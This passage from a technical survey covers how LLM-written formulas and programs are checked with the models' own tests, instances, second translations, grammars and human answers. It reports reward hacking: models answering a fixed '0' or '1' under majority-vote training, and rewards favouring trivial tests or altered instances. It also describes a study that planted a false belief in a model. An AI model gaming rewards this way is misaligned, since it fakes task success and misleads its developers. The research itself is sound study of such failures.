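When a formula fails the instance check, a system can prompt the model to correct it or try other formulas until one passes. It can also use the results of many checks to train the model. All three methods can produce better formulas, but they also give wrong formulas more chances to pass.

### Repairing a formula

In semantic self-verification, a failed instance can go back to the model along with the definitions, the formula and the wording of the constraint. The failure shows only that these are inconsistent, so the model first analyses where the mistake lies. It can then correct one or more of the definitions, the formula and the instance.

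One sample in the repair prompt uses the constraint that Vladimir eats the same kind of food as Wendy at some meal. The formula wrongly requires them to eat different foods at every meal, so the solver returns UNSAT for a positive instance in which both eat fish for breakfast. In the sample analysis, the definitions and the instance are correct, and a new formula that requires the same food at one or more meals replaces the original.

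The model needs to be able to change the instance, because the instance may be wrong. But it can also easily remove the conflict by changing a correct instance instead of fixing the formalization, much as one of the engineering students in *POETIC* first changed the numbers instead of the equation. Raza and Milic-Frayling's algorithm reduces this risk by generating new instances after every repair, so the repaired program isn't checked against an instance that the model adjusted to fit it.

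The algorithm in the paper attempts a repair only if the program has produced no answer, and the repair prompt covers only positive instances that turn out to be impossible. This suits formulas that are too restrictive, since they can rule out every answer option. The "for some" formula for Stacy and Yolanda is too permissive. It leaves three possible answers, so the algorithm would test the same program again with new instances instead of repairing it. The paper still uses this formula to illustrate repair, which doesn't quite match the algorithm.

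Raza and Milic-Frayling measured the benefit of repair and repeated sampling on AR-LSAT with GPT-4. The full system allowed two repairs and tried four *temperatures*, settings that control how much a model's output varies between attempts. It answered 71.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.7% without repair or extra temperatures. They also measured the two features separately:

| Feature | Gain in accuracy | Gain in coverage |
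|---|---|---|
| Repair | 6.1 points | 5.2 points |
| Several temperatures | 10.0 points | 12.2 points |

Trying several temperatures more than doubled coverage, which started at 10.9%. Repair stopped helping after three attempts.

The instances account for only part of the higher accuracy. A later attempt can change the result by passing the check or by producing an answer where earlier programs gave none. Raza and Milic-Frayling found that the system relied more on programs, and less on GPT-4's answers in words, as the number of attempts grew.

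### When the test is wrong

Repair works best when most failed checks come from errors in the formula. In Raza and Milic-Frayling's sample of failed checks, only 10% had a correct program and a wrong example, so sending the program back for repair usually made sense.

The share of failed formalizations that are actually correct should rise as models improve. In the earlier worked example, 70% of the formalizations were correct and each was tested on four instances. About 31% of those that failed were correct. If 95% of the formalizations had been correct and nothing else had changed, 78% of the failures would have been correct formalizations that failed because of a bad instance. A model that revised its formula after every failed test would then damage more formulas than it repaired.

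Chen, Tao and colleagues observed this with programs. They gave four models two rounds to correct programs that failed the models' own tests. They told the models either only that a program had failed, or also the details of the failed test, including its expected output. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with correct tests. The table shows the share of HumanEval problems solved under the stricter version of the benchmark's tests.

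| Model | First attempt | Own tests, failure only | Own tests, with details | Correct tests, with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 92.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 69.5% | 67.1% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 84.1% |

All four models could repair programs when the tests were correct, but made their programs worse when they relied on tests they had written. Test details helped when the tests were correct but hurt when the models had written them, because a wrong expected output gives the model a specific wrong target.

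The results were better on LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems from programming contests. GPT-4o improved from 46.0% to 49.1% when the feedback was only that a program had failed. Its first attempts were wrong more often there, so a failed test was more likely to indicate a real mistake. Claude's score stayed at 55.8% with the same feedback and fell to 49.3% when the feedback included details. The other two models got worse with either kind of feedback.

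Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried leaving out the expected output and the verdict. They gave the model only a record of how the program's variables changed as it ran on a test input, and the model had to judge whether the program was behaving correctly. After two rounds, GPT-4o's score on HumanEval rose from 87.8% to 88.4%, while Claude's fell from 89.0% to 87.2%. Leaving out the output and verdict avoided most of the damage but brought little improvement. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at recognizing a faulty test.

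### Trying until something passes

Raza and Milic-Frayling's system stops at the first program that passes. If each of the four temperatures allows an original program and two repairs, one question can have as many as twelve attempts. Suppose that every attempt is wrong and that a wrong program passes with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of the twelve passes is

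1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

A check that rejects 19 out of 20 wrong programs would therefore approve a wrong answer to almost half of such questions.

A formula that passes on the twelfth attempt isn't necessarily less trustworthy than one that passes on the first. If the model formalizes a particular rule correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, and correct and wrong formulas pass with probabilities a and b, the first formula to pass is correct with probability

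pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

This expression doesn't include the number of earlier failures. Extra attempts reduce precision because some rules are harder than others. If the model never formalizes a rule correctly, a single attempt will rarely pass the check, but with many attempts, a wrong formalization may pass.

Suppose there are 10,000 rules. The model formalizes 9,000 of them correctly on 90% of attempts and never gets the other 1,000 right. A correct formula passes the check 80% of the time, and a wrong one passes 5% of the time.

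| Attempts allowed | Correct formulas that pass | Wrong formulas that pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,480 | 95 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 8,887 | 247 | 97.3% |
| 12 | 8,938 | 522 | 94.5% |

The first few extra attempts are worthwhile, since they add about 2,400 correct formulas and 150 wrong ones. The next eight add only 51 correct formulas and 275 wrong ones.

GPT-4 did much better than this on the law-school questions, where none of its roughly 63 wrong answers passed. If each had come from twelve independent wrong programs, each with a 5% chance of passing, about 29 would have passed. If all 63 × 12 = 756 attempts had been independent, zero passes would put the chance of passing at no more than about 0.4% per attempt, at the usual 5% significance level. The real limit is higher, because some attempts produced no program and others probably repeated an earlier mistake. Still, repeated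 attempts did not noticeably reduce precision in this experiment, and the single-answer requirement must have helped.

One way to compensate for many attempts is to generate new instances after a formula passes and test it again. In the example with twelve attempts, a second independent check with the same pass rates would leave about 7,150 correct formulas and 26 wrong ones, a precision of 99.6%. But a formula based on the same misreading of the rule as its instances would probably pass again.

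*CoSPlay* (2026) combines selection with repair, using programs and tests that may all be wrong. It replaces programs that fail every test, and rewrites the tests that the fewest programs pass. It then uses the tests with the most support to correct programs that fail them, and replaces tests that give every program the same result. A test that no program passes may be wrong, or it may be the only test that exposes a bug in all the programs, so *CoSPlay* generates new programs before discarding it.

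### LLM-ARC and training with known answers

Kalyanpur and colleagues' system, LLM-ARC, uses model-written tests for both repair and training. GPT-4 Turbo translates a problem into Answer Set Programming, a language whose solver finds the situations that satisfy a set of rules, which it calls solutions. Each test can add facts to the program and then states one of four expectations:

- Certain statements are true in every solution.
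- They are true in at least one solution.
- They are true in none.
- The added facts contradict the program.

For the enrolment rule, a test could add that Ben takes Logic and isn't a student, with a contradiction as the expected result. Such a test is the same as a negative instance. The model also explains how each test checks the meaning of the rules involved.

If a test fails, the solver returns an explanation, and the model can revise the program or the test. Kalyanpur and colleagues ran the system on FOLIO with 8 or 20 sample problems in the prompt. They also ran it without their guidelines on which tests to write for each kind of statement.

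| Samples in the prompt | No tests | Tests without guidelines | Tests with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 74.6% | 78.7% | 81.2% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 80.2% | 85.8% |

With 20 samples, tests written without guidelines gave a worse result than no tests. The difference is only about six problems out of roughly 200, but it fits what Chen, Tao and colleagues found for programs. Tests written with guidelines gave a gain of about 13 problems with 8 samples and about five with 20, so better prompts left less for the tests to correct.

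Retries raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points, but only the first two helped. Kalyanpur and colleagues looked at problems with a wrong final answer and at least one failed test. In about a third of them, the model had returned its program and tests unchanged.

They then used the system to train GPT-4. They ran the version with 8 samples on FOLIO's 1,001 training problems and kept 918 records whose final answer matched the dataset's label. Some records went straight from the problem to a program that passed all its tests. Others showed a faulty program, the solver's feedback and the corrected version. The trained model scored 88.3%, solving about five more problems than the best untrained version.

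The labels let the researchers discard programs that passed their own tests but gave a wrong answer. This could not remove every wrong formula, because a FOLIO problem has only three possible answers and a wrong formula can easily lead to the right one. Even this partial check is impossible for a new rule with no known consequences.

A developer without labels could train on every formalization that passes its instances. In the earlier example with shared errors, about 95% of this training data would be correct, but more than three-quarters of the remaining mistakes would be ones the check cannot detect. Training on these mistakes could make the model repeat them more often.

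### Rewards for passing the model's own tests

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. For programs, the reward usually depends on correct tests, which take people time to write. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether a model's own tests could replace human-written ones.

Fan and colleagues first rewarded a model for writing a program that passed all its own tests, without training it to write better tests. The model wrote the tests once before training in one version and wrote new ones during training in the other. Neither version improved the average score of any of the three models. They suggest that the tests were too weak to distinguish correct programs from plausible wrong ones.

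They then trained each model to write both programs and tests. For every problem, the model wrote eight programs and eight sets of tests. A selection method such as CodeT or B⁴ used the test results to choose a group of programs that were probably correct, and the model received a reward for each program in the group. The reward for a test was

agreement + λ × (share of mutants killed)

with a penalty if the test did not run. Agreement is 1 if a program from the chosen group passes the test and 0 otherwise, and the mutants come from that program. Without the second term, a test that accepts every program would earn the full reward. The weight λ rose from 1 to 1.5 during training, so that the model learned to write valid tests before concentrating on demanding ones.

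The table gives average scores on four collections of programming problems. The fifth column uses the best of four selection methods for each model.

| Model | Untrained | Own tests, written once | Own tests, new ones during training | Programs and tests trained together | With ten labelled problems | Correct tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.0% | 17.1% | 16.6% | 20.2% | 21.1% | 21.6% |
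| Qwen3 4B | 30.4% | 29.6% | 30.3% | 34.6% | 35.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 34.7% | 31.1% | 32.9% | 39.8% | 42.2% | 43.2% |

For the 7B model, the increase from 34.7% to 39.8% depends on choosing the best of four selection methods after seeing the results. The other three reached only 35.1% to 36.3%. No method was best for every model, so someone without labelled problems wouldn't know which to use.

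Fan and colleagues also found that a selection method can become less reliable during training, a problem they named *selector drift*. CodeT and B⁴ make fixed assumptions about how often programs and tests are right, but training changes both rates. To correct for this drift, the researchers tried 80 settings of B⁴ on ten problems with known solutions before every training step and kept the setting that selected the most correct programs.

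This brought all three models close to the results of training with correct tests, even though it used few labels. Without the reward for killing mutants, the 7B model's average fell from 42.2% to 35.3%, hardly better than before training.

Trivial tests remain a danger even when correct tests are available. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), every training problem comes with correct tests, but rewarding a model-written test merely because correct programs pass it would still favour tests that accept every program. The reward also has to depend on whether the test rejects incorrect programs. Developers who used an instance check as a reward would need a similar safeguard, because a model could otherwise learn to write instances like "Ana, a student, takes Logic", which Formulas A, B and C all allow.

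### A misreading that survived training

Harder tests cannot correct a mistake that the model makes in both the program and the tests. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) studied such mistakes by teaching one to a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, which then usually read "at most n" as "fewer than n".

The model then generated its own training tasks. For each task, it wrote a one-sentence specification, a program that implemented it and one input. The program's output on that input was the answer key. The model answered each task eight times, seeing only the specification and the input, and trained on the answers that matched the key. In a comparison version, the model from before the preparation, which didn't have the planted error, wrote the program instead.

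| Source of the answer key | Correct answers about "at most" after three rounds |
|---|---|
| The model's own program | 0–3% |
| A program by the model without the planted error | 23–58% |

The planted model had started at 3% to 5%. In three audited rounds, its own program gave the misread answer on all 1,302 checkable tasks of this kind. The misreading was already in the code, so running the program did not correct it. With the other model's keys, one run continued for six rounds and reached 88%.

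Running code did correct mistakes about the programming language itself, though it can't establish what a sentence means. The original model usually expected Python to round 54.5 to 55, but Python rounds such ties to the nearest even number, 54. After training on the results of real programs, the share of answers with this mistake fell from about 61% to 4%.

Even a correct key may not help if the model never gives the right answer. Chauhan and colleagues also taught the model to count from zero when asked for the "k-th smallest" number in a list, so it gave the second smallest when asked for the first. It made this mistake on at least 99% of attempts. Like many reinforcement-learning systems, the training loop used only tasks the model solved on some but not all of its eight attempts, so it discarded nearly every task that could have corrected the mistake. After six rounds with the other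 model's keys, the rate of misread answers fell only from 100% to 96%.

Correcting "at most" also had a side effect. Asked how many prices were at most 16, the model sometimes included 17 in the count if 16 was not in the list. In the four main runs, between 18% and 38% of its answers to such questions were too high after three rounds, compared with 1% to 7% beforehand. The limit was missing from the list in only 4 of the 10,924 training tasks the model had written, so the rule "count up to the next number at or above the limit" fitted nearly all the data as well as the correct rule did. Chauhan and colleagues couldn't establish that this caused the errors, since some of the reasoning the model trained on was also wrong. Even so, the training tasks had the same weakness as an instance set that never tests one side of a rule.

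They asked the model for the missing cases. None of the 2,061 resulting tasks they could check had the limit missing from the list, but the model often changed the specification, for example by adding that the limit itself didn't count. The misreading then became the correct answer to the new task, and the other model's program agreed with it.

### Training towards the majority answer

Another line of research rewards a model for giving consistent answers. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, the model answers a question many times, and training treats its most common answer as correct, so no one has to supply a solution or a test.

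Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways in which the vote can go wrong. A small sample may happen to favour an answer that the model doesn't usually give, and more votes will correct this. But if the model's usual answer is wrong, more votes only make the wrong result more certain. For a question with two possible answers, suppose each vote is correct with probability ½ − γ or less. With m independent votes,

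P(majority is wrong) ≥ 1 − e^(−2mγ²)

For example, if each vote is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training makes this worse, because the reward makes the popular wrong answer more likely, which increases its majority in the next round. Wrong majorities are also much more common on difficult questions, where people would most like help.

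In an extreme case, the model stops answering the question and gives a fixed answer instead. During training in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer "1" to almost every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer was 1. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to answer 0. On a question about dissolving sucrose in water and another about the speed of a wheel, the model's reasoning reached the correct result, but it gave 0 as its final answer and received the full reward.

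Rising agreement among a model's answers can be the first sign of trouble. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), the share of answers that agreed with the majority rose much faster when the model trained with majority voting than when it trained on true answers. A developer who saw only the agreement rate might conclude that voting worked better.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Ignoring the answer itself.** *Don't Peek at the Answer* still rewards agreement, but the reward no longer acts directly on the words of the final answer. The model's accuracy then stayed close to that of training with true answers.
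- **Abstaining.** In *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), an answer earns a reward only if it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead over the alternatives.
- **Giving uncertain votes less influence.** Wang and colleagues make more cautious updates when the votes are divided. Their method matched or beat the best competing one in 24 of 30 comparisons.
- **Using outside evidence.** *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to votes that a tool has verified.
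- **Buying some true answers.** *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) explores which wrong majorities are most worth correcting when a developer can afford only a few labels.

Abstaining and cautious updates help when the votes are divided, but neither can identify a mistake that the model makes consistently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that identifying such a mistake is generally impossible without outside information. The same limit applies to an instance check in which GPT-5 misreads "colleagues" the same way every time.

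It is still unclear when training without labels works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch of problems have something in common. Shared errors push the model in the same direction, but unrelated errors push it in different directions and can partly cancel out, so training may succeed even if many individual votes are wrong.

Buying labels is the most direct solution, but the result depends on which problems are labeled. In a preliminary experiment, *When Self-Belief Misleads* compared several ways to choose which wrong majority answers to correct on a fixed budget. Training still collapsed when the choice was random or based on the spread of the model's answers. It worked best when the researchers corrected the cases where the true answer would change the training signal most, but they had to know the true answers already to find those cases.

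## Evidence from other translations, other models and people

An instance check cannot expose a mistake that the model makes in both the formula and the instances. Other checks compare the formula with a second translation, another model's work, a grammar's analysis of the sentence, or a person's answers. They are most useful when they catch mistakes that the instance check misses.

### How much a second check can add

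Suppose the existing check passes a correct formula for a share c of all problems and a wrong formula for a share w. A new check then rejects a share f of those correct formulas and misses a share m of the wrong ones. If the system makes one attempt at each problem, its precision becomes

c(1 − f) / (c(1 − f) + wm)

With c = 80% and w = 5%, precision is 94.1% before the new check. If f = 10% and m = 40%, the new check raises precision to 97.3%. But m refers only to wrong formulas that have already passed the old check. If the new check misses the same mistakes as the old one, m is 1 and precision falls slightly, to 93.5%, because the new check rejects only correct formulas.

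A system that keeps trying until a formula passes can do worse. When the new check rejects a correct formula, a later wrong one gets a chance to pass. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, prove that for a fixed sequence of candidate formulas, the new share of wrong formulas that pass, w′, has these limits:

mw ≤ w′ ≤ w + cf

In the example, w′ could be anywhere from 2% to 13%, compared with 5% before.

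### Three translations of one answer

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model first translates the policy into logical rules. When the chatbot answers a customer's question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into a premise and a conclusion, using the vocabulary of those rules.

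A solver then tests whether all three translations support the same claim, "if the premise, then the conclusion". If they do, the solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premise and the company's rules. The service approves the answer only if the conclusion follows. If the translations disagree, the service shows two of them, along with a situation in which one is true and the other false.

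The shared vocabulary is essential. Brunello and colleagues give correct formulas for "Every student passed some exam" that use different predicates, so a solver would not find them equivalent.

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers about policy documents, three times each. The table compares it with a single language model that judged the answers directly.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Soundness | Precision |
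|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| Three translations that must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% |

The reported soundness above 99% is the share of all decisions, including rejections, that were not wrong approvals, so a service that rejected everything would score 100%. About one in 18 of the answers that the service approved was wrong, and it rejected 85% of the correct answers.

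Requiring three translations to agree removed 63% of the wrong approvals, but also 47% of the correct ones, so precision rose by only about two points. Claude's precision was nearly as high, and it approved almost four times as many correct answers.

An and colleagues consider the rejections acceptable because a company can revise a rejected answer or refer the customer to a person. Three rounds of automatic revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46% on policies from six businesses, though the service itself determined which revised answers were valid.

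Comparing the translations cannot reveal a mistake in the policy rules, because all three rely on the same rules. In the main test, nobody had reviewed those rules. In a smaller test with an airline's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the rules. Wrong approvals fell from two to none, and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. The reviewers had kept only about a third of the test questions separate from their work, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

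### From the formula back to words

In a *round-trip* check, a model describes its formula in words, writes a new formula from that description, and has a solver test whether the two formulas are equivalent. Suppose the model mistranslates "only students can be enrolled in courses" as Formula B, then accurately describes Formula B as "every student is enrolled in at least one course". If the model formalizes that description correctly, it produces Formula B again, and the check passes despite the mistranslation.

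The second formalization doesn't use the original rule, so the round trip mainly tests whether the model can describe and rewrite its own formula. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that if the first formula leaves out a condition, the description and the second formula can leave it out too.

*FOL-Proof* reports an experiment that confirms this weakness. It tested a round-trip check with a 7-billion-parameter model on correct formulas from ProofWriter and on versions of them with small deliberate errors. The check accepted 90% of the correct formulas, but also 78% of the altered ones. On longer sentences, a majority vote of three such models rejected nearly everything, including 99% of the correct formulas. Larger models would describe and rewrite formulas more accurately, but a wrong formula would still pass if the model described it faithfully.

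Amrollahi and colleagues used much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Without repair, between 45% and 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the type of law. One of the researchers then judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed:

| Result of the round trip | Formulas | Faithful | One detail wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
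| Passed | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| Failed | 11 | 8 | 3 |

The difference is in the right direction, but a split at least this favourable would occur about 21% of the time even if passing were unrelated to faithfulness. Most of the formulas that failed were also correct.

Repair raised Claude's pass rate on traffic rules from 45% to 85%, but about three-quarters of the repairs changed only the description or the second formula. Many rules therefore probably started passing without any change to the formula under test. That is fine if the description was the problem, but the higher pass rate doesn't mean the formulas improved.

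Comparing the description with the original rule avoids this problem. For Formula B, a careful reader would notice the difference between "every student is enrolled" and "only students can be enrolled". *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a system that formalizes statements about Java programs and uses such a comparison. A model describes each candidate formula, then judges whether every clause of the rule appears in the description and every clause of the description appears in the rule. Monty averages eight of these judgements and discards candidates that score below 0.6.

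One of their rules is that inserting an element into a list at a valid index puts it at that index. A candidate formula covered only positions before the end of the list, although inserting at the end is also valid. Its description included "less than the list size", and the comparison lowered its score to 0.525. Another candidate failed if the inserted element was null, Java's value for "no object". Its description, that the element at the index "equals the inserted element", left out this error, and the candidate received a perfect score.

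Monty also runs the Java code to see which candidates hold, and can ask a user to choose between two of them. On 416 tasks, the whole system raised the precision of Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, from 75.0% to 91.6%. On 96 of those tasks, GPT-5.5's precision rose from 88.5% to 95.6%, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose only from 90.6% to 92.6%.

The comparison of words probably contributed only part of this. Across all the datasets, a correct candidate scored higher than a wrong one about 66% of the time, counting ties as half, whereas random scores would give 50%. A model that judged the formulas directly, without descriptions, achieved 62%. The comparison can also fail to reveal a misread word. A model that thinks "colleagues" means all other professors will accept a description that says "all other professors".

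### Asking about a case on which two formulas differ

When a model has written two candidate formulas, a solver can look for a situation that one allows and the other forbids. Suppose the candidates for the enrolment rule are Formula A, which requires everyone enrolled to be a student, and Formula C, which bars professors from enrolling. Both formulas give the same results for Ana and Ben. The solver can return a case in which Cara, who is both a student and a professor, takes Logic. If someone confirms that the rule allows this, Formula C is wrong.

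This *distinguishing instance* addresses a major weakness of self-generated instances, which is that the model has to guess which cases matter. The two formulas differ only on people like Cara and Dan, so a solver that compares the formulas will find such a person. GPT-5's own instances included no one like them.

With more candidates, the best question divides them evenly. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, use this principle in TiCoder, a system for choosing between programs. A model writes several programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every program on every test. If a programs pass a test and b fail it, the test's score is

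min(a, b) / max(a, b)

The score is 1 for an even split and 0 if all the programs agree. TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score, then discards the programs that conflict with the user's answer. If every split is even, three questions are enough to choose among eight programs, and ten are enough for about a thousand.

A model can answer the question instead of a person. *FOL-Proof* briefly describes a system named CLOVER, in which a solver finds situations where candidate formulas disagree and a language model chooses between the formulas. This guarantees that each situation tests a real difference, but the model may misread the rule in the same way that produced the wrong formula.

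The method also depends on having a correct candidate. If every candidate contains the same mistake, the solver finds no disagreement and the user is not asked a question. In Monty's main test, only nine of the 416 tasks for each of two models produced a question with a correct candidate among the choices. A simulated user's answers, based on the reference formalization, led to the correct candidate in all nine cases with one model and seven with the other.

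### Tests from a stronger model

A different model may not repeat the first one's mistakes, though models often share errors. Chen and colleagues tried using a second model with CodeT, which chooses programs by their agreement with generated tests. They replaced the tests from four weaker models with tests from code-davinci-002, the strongest model in the study. The table shows how often CodeT then chose a correct program.

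| Model that wrote the programs | HumanEval, own tests | HumanEval, stronger model's tests | MBPP, own tests | MBPP, stronger model's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 44.5% | 47.1% | 55.4% | 59.7% |
| code-davinci-001 | 50.2% | 52.0% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| InCoder | 20.6% | 26.8% | 34.4% | 50.3% |
| CodeGen | 36.7% | 47.7% | 49.5% | 60.0% |

Every model gained, and the two from outside the Codex family, InCoder and CodeGen, gained the most. Those two also wrote the least accurate tests, so they had the most to gain from better ones, and their larger gains don't show that independence was responsible. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a second model whose tests were no more accurate than the first model's.

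Anyone with access to a stronger model could also have it write the programs. With tests written by the stronger code-davinci-002, code-cushman-001 reached 47.1% on HumanEval, about the same as code-davinci-002 achieved with a single attempt and no tests. When code-davinci-002 wrote both the programs and the tests, CodeT reached 65.8%. Using another model's tests therefore makes most sense when the stronger model is too expensive to use for everything, or when two equally good models tend to make different mistakes.

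A second model can also help locate an error. When a round trip failed, Amrollahi and colleagues asked a model which step had changed the meaning. GPT-5.2 picked the first formula in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 still did everything else, the share of rules that passed after repair rose from 83% to 91% for traffic and from 79% to 95% for wildlife.

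The cause was partly the prompt, which instructed the model to check the first formula first and stop at the first error. When GPT-5.2 was prompted to consider all the steps together, it attributed the error to the first formula for only 9% of the traffic rules. So a better prompt might have achieved some of the same improvement without a second model.

### Readings from a grammar

*FOL-Proof* compares the model's formula with other translations of the sentence, which it produces without giving the sentence to a language model. It uses the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules that linguists wrote by hand, to find the sentence's possible grammatical structures. Another program works out the possible orders of the quantifiers and negations, and a converter turns each result into a formula. Z3 then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them.

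The grammar gives two readings of "Every student read a book". Either each student read some book, or they all read the same book. A formula passes if it matches either reading. If the grammar or the converter cannot handle a sentence, *FOL-Proof* abstains instead of rejecting the formula.

The method was highly accurate on the sentences it could handle. In a test with 1,000 correct formulas for long sentences and 1,000 altered ones, it classified all 2,000 correctly, while the best of three small language models classified 74% correctly. When small models wrote the formulas for four collections of sentences, the method's classifications matched the references in at least 99.7% of cases.

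This kind of checking can leave many questions unanswered. In one experiment, *FOL-Proof* passed a puzzle to a solver only if it had approved the formula for every sentence. All the resulting answers were correct, but it answered only 26% of the ProofWriter questions, 57% of PrOntoQA and 70% of RuleTaker, a similar collection. These collections contain simple, regular sentences, so a set of university regulations would probably cause far more abstentions.

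Adapting the converter to each collection also took work, which the developers did with the help of a language model. They tested the resulting settings on cases from the same collections, so the accuracy may be higher than it would be on unfamiliar text.

A more basic limitation is that *FOL-Proof* does not check what words mean. It matches predicates to the words of the sentence by spelling and grammatical form, so it can approve a formula that contains the predicate Colleague without determining who counts as a colleague. A formula that instead defines colleagues, for example as two professors who teach a course together, may not match any reading, because *FOL-Proof* does not break words down into definitions.

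The grammar also allows some readings that people rarely intend, and it can't identify which reading the writer meant. Five of the ten wrong approvals for long sentences involved the form "Some A is not P". *FOL-Proof* accepted formulas that meant "no A is P", as if "some student does not take Logic" meant that no student takes it.

### People who confirm examples

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers from Microsoft and universities. Each programmer did three short tasks with three versions of a programming assistant. For each task, a model had supplied four wrong programs and the researchers had added a correct one, which the programmer had to find. One version just showed all five programs. Another first showed two tests and asked whether each was right. The third showed only the tests' inputs and asked the programmer for the outputs.

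| | Programs only | Confirm or reject tests | Supply outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tasks | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Mental effort, from 0 to 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Only the version with confirmation gave a statistically significant improvement in correctness. Both versions with tests reduced the effort that programmers reported, and neither took significantly more or less time.

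The tests probably helped in other ways besides ruling out wrong programs. The researchers had chosen tests that would leave three or four of the five programs, so a random guess among those would succeed at most a third of the time. The tests may also have helped programmers understand the task, and they gave programmers something to run the programs on.

People made mistakes too. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with this output confirmed it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had suggested it. A suggested answer can therefore correct a person's mistake or introduce one. If a person responds incorrectly, TiCoder discards every correct program.

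In a larger test with four models, a simulated user answered questions using a reference solution. Within five questions, the share of problems with a correct first choice rose by about 46 percentage points on average. Real users would benefit less because they sometimes answer incorrectly. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier paper on TiCoder, also used simulated users. Finding a test that matched the user's intention took an average of 1.5 to 1.7 questions, depending on the collection of problems.

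A person would have to give 258 answers to confirm every instance from one run of Cunha and Macedo's experiment. People could instead be asked only about instances on which candidate formulas disagree, but this would miss mistakes that all the candidates share. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* recommends asking people where the expected behaviour is unclear and keeping their answers with the tests. It lists comparing targeted questions with approving every test as future research.

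### Independence, coverage and cost

The coverage figures in this table measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of how often each check produces a usable result.

| Check | Errors that can survive | Coverage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several translations | A misreading common to the models, or a mistake in rules they all use | 15% of correct answers approved | Three model calls, 5–15 seconds |
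| Round trip | An error that the description repeats | 45–67% of legal rules passed before repair | Two extra model calls |
| Comparison of the description with the rule | A misread word, or a detail missing from the description | 83–97% of Monty's main tasks received a formula | Eight model judgements per candidate |
| Distinguishing instance | A mistake in every candidate | Only rules with differing candidates | One answer per question |
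| Tests from another model | A mistake common to both models | Any problem for which the model can write tests | Access to a second model |
| Grammar | A misunderstood word, or an unlikely reading | 26–70% of puzzles answered | Adaptation to each kind of text |
| Confirmation by people | A slip, or the person's own misreading | Any example a person can judge | Under five minutes per task with TiCoder |

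The grammar is the most independent of the automatic checks, since linguists wrote it and it doesn't learn from the text that language models train on. It is well suited to catching a reversed "if … then" or a wrong quantifier in a simple sentence. But a model is unlikely to repeat these mistakes in its instances, so an instance check may already catch many of them. Misunderstood words are harder to catch, and the grammar helps little with them. A person can correct them, and can do so much more easily by looking at a distinguishing instance than by reading formulas.

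### Rules that the words do not settle

Suppose two universities adopt the rule "Every student must read a book". One means that all students must read the same book, and the other means that each student may choose a different one. A system that receives only this sentence cannot tell which meaning is intended. It will be wrong for one university if it always returns the same formula, and if it chooses at random, it can be right for both only by luck. Using more models, translations or grammars doesn't change this, because they are all based on the same sentence.

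Such ambiguity is common. *FOL-Proof* cites human audits in which up to 48% of the sentences in translation datasets had more than one legitimate formalization. A good model can use context, which often makes one reading much more likely, but that reading is still a guess about what the writer meant.

Under the airline policy in An and colleagues' study, passengers may receive a refund if their flight leaves at least five hours late. The policy doesn't specify whether this includes passengers who waited and took the flight. A solver can generate an example of such a passenger, but only the airline can decide whether that passenger should get a refund.

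Lahiri gives a similar example with TiCoder. A user asks for the shared elements of two lists, without mentioning duplicates. TiCoder shows a test in which the result contains an element more than once, and the user rejects it. This one answer establishes that the program should not keep duplicates.

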